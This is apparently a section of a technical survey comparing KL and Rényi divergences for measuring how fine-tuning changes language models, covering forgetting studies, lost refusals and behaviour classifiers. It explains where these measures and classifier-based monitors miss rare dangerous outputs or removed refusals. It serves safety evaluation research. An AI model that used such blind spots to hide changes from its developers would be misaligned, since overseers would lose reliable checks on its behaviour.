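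The direct rates for YAML loading also depend on what the test counts as a failure. At steps 8 and 9, every directly counted failure used a safe loading function but mishandled an error, so none showed the security flaw the test was designed to find.

The evidence covers one model, Qwen3-8B, on fixed prompts with short code answers, and only failures common enough to count directly at least five times. ALE also needs both models' full token probabilities and an automatic way to recognise the failure. It gives no estimate if more than half of the labelled batch fails, because the line it extrapolates has usually begun to bend by then. In one such case, extrapolating would have given estimates that were too high by factors of 11 and 71.

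Failure rates measured in this way also give lower bounds on divergence. In the regular-expression task, further safety training cut the failure rate from 2.9% to 0.019%. If these rates are exact, the D_2 of the later checkpoint from the earlier one is at least 0.03 nats, and in the opposite direction it is at least 1.7 nats. Almost eliminating a rare failure therefore has little effect on D_2(π‖π0).

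## When is KL the better measure, and what do all of these measures overlook?

KL is the better measure when the concern is forgetting, a broad loss of earlier skills. In several experiments, models with a larger KL divergence from the base model had usually forgotten more, although the link is weaker in language models than in a small test network. High-order Rényi divergences depend mainly on a few responses with extreme likelihood ratios, and they barely increase when fine-tuning removes a behaviour. None of these measures, including KL, distinguishes harmful changes from harmless ones.

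### KL as a predictor of forgetting

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning on example answers with reinforcement learning that used a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, science questions or tool use, with dozens of combinations of settings. They then tested each model on six unrelated benchmarks, including common-sense reasoning, instruction following and programming. Among models with the same score on the new task, those trained with supervised fine-tuning had lost much more of their earlier skills.

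They needed many more runs to find out what predicts forgetting, so they switched to a small image classifier trained to label both digits and clothing. On digits, any label of the right parity counted as correct, so many different output distributions were equally good. They fine-tuned the classifier on digits alone, measured how much worse it became at clothing, and collected about 500 models for each training method. For each measure, the table shows how much of the variation in forgetting a quadratic fit explained.

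| Measure, on the new task unless stated | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(π0‖π) | 0.96 |
| KL(π‖π0) | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| L2 distance between output distributions | 0.56 |
| Change in weights (three versions) | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations (two versions) | 0.52 to 0.55 |

KL(π0‖π) was the best predictor, but KL(π‖π0), the direction developers usually report, did almost as well. In the language models, KL(π0‖π) explained 71% of the variation. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy.

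The experiments did not test χ² or any Rényi order other than 1, and the digit task could hardly have distinguished between the orders. Initial training taught the classifier to give each digit's five correct labels equal probability. A model that then learns to give only one of them makes that label five times as likely, so D_α(π‖π0) is about 1.6 nats at every order.

To test whether distance from the base model causes the forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues also calculated the error-free label distribution closest to the base model in KL and used it to generate labels for supervised fine-tuning. The resulting models forgot even less than those trained by reinforcement learning. This distribution filters out the base model's incorrect labels and keeps the correct ones in their original proportions, so it minimises D_α(π‖π0) at every order, not just at order 1, which is KL. The experiment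 is therefore good evidence for staying close to the base model, but not for using KL to measure closeness.

### Replications and challenges

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) measured KL(π0‖π) for two small language models, each trained with three methods on three tasks. The KL values ranged from 0.4 to 1,255, and their correlation with forgetting was 0.52, or 0.62 using the logarithm of KL. Reinforcement learning produced the smallest divergences and the least forgetting on every task, as Shenfeld and colleagues had found. But a larger KL did not always mean more forgetting. A Llama model trained by reinforcement learning on number puzzles had a KL of 71 and lost no performance on other tasks. After supervised fine-tuning on instruction following, the same model had a KL of 61, but its performance on other tasks fell by 26%.

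*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested the claim by training models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on new documents. For invented news stories, the correlations between KL on the training data and losses in maths and instruction following ranged from 0.22 to 0.54. For biomedical documents, three of the four correlations were negative, the lowest being −0.55. Each correlation came from only six trained models, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 in size to be statistically significant at the 5% level. These results therefore neither confirm nor refute the link.

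In the same paper, the models lost the most in instruction following, maths and coding, the skills that had improved most in their earlier fine-tuning. A single KL value cannot show this pattern. Across benchmarks, the correlation between the earlier gain and the later loss was between 0.56 and 0.98 for the four models tested.

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, attribute forgetting to weight changes. They compared GRPO with evolution strategies, which make random changes to the weights and favour those that score well. On number puzzles with a small Qwen model, both methods learned the task, but evolution strategies also lowered accuracy on a common-sense benchmark by about 10% from its peak. They changed far more of the weights than GRPO did, and the changes were about 1,000 times larger. Because the experiment compared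 only two methods, it cannot separate the effect of large weight changes from that of a large change in outputs. Shenfeld and colleagues found that weight changes predicted forgetting poorly, and that the apparent sparsity of reinforcement-learning updates disappeared when they trained at higher numerical precision.

Some researchers already treat the link between KL and forgetting as settled. *GFT* (2026) uses average KL on the training data as a proxy for forgetting, though it also reports benchmark losses, which ranked its methods in much the same way. But KL can also rise when training is going well. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert shows a run without a KL penalty in which KL climbed and then fluctuated while the reward kept improving, and he describes this as a healthy curve.

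None of these studies tested χ² or a Rényi order other than 1 as a predictor of lost skills or lost safety behaviour. Laidlaw, Zhang and their colleagues compared KL with χ² and higher Rényi orders as training penalties, to see which gave the best reward. It is still an open question which divergence best predicts these losses.

### Why an average suits broad losses

There is a theoretical reason to expect KL to track forgetting. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) considers a model that has fully learned an old task, so that its predictions p match the true frequencies of the answers. If later training changes the predictions to p′, the average log loss on the old task rises by

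Σ p log(1/p′) − Σ p log(1/p) = KL(p‖p′)

Forgetting, measured in this way, is therefore exactly KL(π0‖π) on the old task. Other Rényi orders do not have this property.

The result applies to prompts from the old task, but Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL on the new task. They did so because a language model has too many earlier tasks to test, and they acknowledge that nobody yet knows why a shift on one task would predict damage on others.

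The data on which a developer applies a KL penalty may matter for the same reason. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) penalises divergence on a sample of earlier training data, and reports that this prevents forgetting better than continuing to train on those data. The context-distillation paper penalised divergence while training on new documents, with mixed results. After training on the news stories, the maths score of a model with 3 billion parameters fell from 37% to 36% with the penalty and to 24% without it. The score of a model with 7 billion parameters fell from 50% to 28% with the penalty and to 24% without it.

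A high-order Rényi divergence can rank fine-tuned models badly when the concern is average performance. The average of any score between 0 and 1 can change by at most the total variation distance. That distance is 0.001 for model A, where fine-tuning made a very rare output more common, and 0.08 for model B, where it made a common output more common. The largest possible change in an average benchmark score is therefore 80 times as large for model B, even though model A has a much higher D_2 and the two models' KL divergences are almost equal.

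KL is a less reliable guide to overoptimization. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked far more alike when they plotted the gold reward against the proxy reward instead of against KL.

### A lost refusal

Suppose a base model refuses a certain request 10% of the time, and fine-tuning removes the refusals but leaves the relative frequencies of all other responses unchanged. This is equivalent to filtering out a tenth of the base model's responses, so D_α(π‖π0) is 0.105 nats at every order. The divergence stays small even at high orders because no response has become much more common.

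Fine-tuning can cause such a loss without rewarding compliance. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a model that produces a mixture of old and new kinds of output and is then trained to imitate examples of only the new kind. The training loss falls as the old kind becomes rarer and is lowest when it has disappeared. If the examples contain no refusals, the training loss does not penalise the model for ceasing to refuse.

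The reversed divergence, D_α(π0‖π), gives weight to responses that the base model used to produce. The table compares the two directions. In the last column, the fine-tuned model still refuses once in a million responses.

| Order | D_α(π‖π0), never refuses | D_α(π0‖π), never refuses | D_α(π0‖π), refuses once in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.948 | 0.606 |
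| 1 (KL) | 0.105 | infinite | 1.06 |
| 2 | 0.105 | infinite | 9.21 |
| ∞ | 0.105 | infinite | 11.5 |

In the usual direction, orders below 1 are no better than high orders at detecting lost refusals. In the reversed direction, the divergence at an order α below 1 is 0.105·α/(1 − α) when the refusals have vanished, so an order slightly below 1 can be used to detect the loss and still gives a finite number.

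Reversed divergences are also easier to estimate in this case. A hundred responses from the base model will contain about ten refusals, and the developer only has to score these under the fine-tuned model. But they may have become very improbable because the fine-tuned model now refuses in different words. Removing a common spelling mistake would also make the reversed KL infinite.

The usual direction, D_α(π‖π0), is still large when fine-tuning removes a behaviour that was nearly universal in the base model. If the base model refuses a request 99.9% of the time and the fine-tuned model never does, the total probability of all other responses has risen 1,000-fold, so D_α(π‖π0) is at least 6.9 nats at every order. The divergence can stay small when the lost behaviour is one that the base model showed only some of the time, such as adding a safety warning to one answer in ten.

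### A harmless sign-off

Suppose fine-tuning adds the same friendly phrase to the end of every response and changes nothing else. If the base model would have added that phrase once in 10²⁰ responses, every response from the fine-tuned model has a likelihood ratio of 10²⁰. D_α is therefore 46 nats at every order, including α = 1 (KL), although a user would barely notice the difference.

The orders give very different values when the model uses the phrase only occasionally. If the phrase ends 1% of responses, KL is 0.40 nats, D_2 is 36.8 and D_∞ is 41.4. A KL limit of 10 nats would allow the phrase in about 23% of responses, while the same limit on D_2 would allow it in fewer than two responses in 100 million. High orders are large for any new wording, even if the model rarely uses it. KL stays small when the new wording is rare, which is an advantage when most new wording is harmless.

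These divergences depend only on the probabilities that the two models give to each response, not on what the response means. Replacing the phrase with instructions for making a weapon would leave all the values above unchanged if the probabilities stayed the same.

A developer who knows about the phrase can remove its effect before comparing the models by adding together the probabilities of each response with and without the phrase. Every divergence in this example then falls to zero. This works for a fixed phrase, but a change of tone or layout can take countless forms, and she cannot add up the probabilities of them all.

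### Comparing behaviours instead of texts

Another option is to sort responses into kinds of behaviour, such as refusals, dangerous help and ordinary answers, and compare how often each model produces each kind. Adding a friendly sign-off then makes no difference, and a refusal counts as lost only if the model no longer refuses in any wording. The comparison also doesn't require access to the models' probabilities.

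In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open-weight language model, to correct its own false claims, using another model with web search to label which claims were false. False claims fell by 58% when the trained model ran with a monitoring system. Only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the model becoming less prone to make false claims. The rest came from the corrections and their effect on the text that followed.

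A divergence between the frequencies of false claims would be less informative than the frequencies themselves, because it wouldn't show whether false claims had become more or less common. If 20% of claims were false at first, a 58% reduction would leave 8.4%, and the two-outcome KL would be 0.051 nats. A rise from 20% to about 34% would give the same value.

Classifying behaviour has three main drawbacks. First, someone has to name the behaviours in advance, so an unexpected failure may be classified as an ordinary answer.

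Classifier errors can also hide rare outputs. Suppose a classifier recognises every rare output from model A but also wrongly flags one ordinary response in 1,000. It would flag about 0.1% of the base model's responses and 0.2% of model A's. D_2 between these frequencies is 0.001 nats, whereas the true value is 6.9.

Finally, when outputs are grouped into categories, these measures miss changes within a category. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2024), fine-tuning a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters lowered its accuracy on difficult multiple-choice questions only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but changed its answer on 32.8% of the questions. If we group the answers only as right or wrong, the KL between the two models' overall frequencies is 0.0009 nats. The paper therefore measures forgetting by how well the fine-tuned model predicts the original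 model's outputs.

Measures based on similarity scores do not need fixed categories. For generative models, *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) recommends measures such as the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares two sets of samples by how similar their members are. If the similarity score reflects meaning, a paraphrase would count as a small change. But if the score never exceeds 1, the measure gives little weight to rare outputs, because the discrepancy is at most twice the total variation distance, which is 0.002 for model A.

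### False alarms and missed tails

Defenders of higher orders can reply that a false alarm takes little effort to check. KL can miss a shift towards rare outputs, as Zhang and colleagues note, and if one of those outputs is dangerous, missing it may be far worse than having to read a few strange but harmless responses. If missing a dangerous output is 100,000 times as bad as having to check an alarm, checking is worthwhile when more than one alarm in 100,000 is real.

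The universal sign-off weakens this argument less than you might expect from its 46 nats, because it adds the same amount to every response's log-ratio. A developer who sorts responses by log-ratio gets the same order as before, and a dangerous response can still appear at the top. A phrase that appears in only some responses causes more trouble because it moves those responses up the list, but the developer can read a few of them, remove the phrase and sort again.

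The reply is much weaker when the divergence is a training penalty, because no one checks the response before the penalty takes effect. If every response ends with the sign-off, χ² is 10²⁰ and KL is 46. Even a tiny χ² penalty would stop the model from learning the sign-off, or a new product name or required legal notice that the base model almost never wrote. Laidlaw and colleagues value this steep penalty because it keeps a model's text close to the base model's, where a KL penalty may let it drift into nonsense. Whether this benefit is worth the lost flexibility depends on how much of the new text is useful.

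An alarm based on a high-order divergence also works only if the sample contains the dangerous output. It does not detect when the fine-tuned model stops refusing requests that the base model refused. To detect that, the developer needs the reversed divergence or a direct count of refusals.
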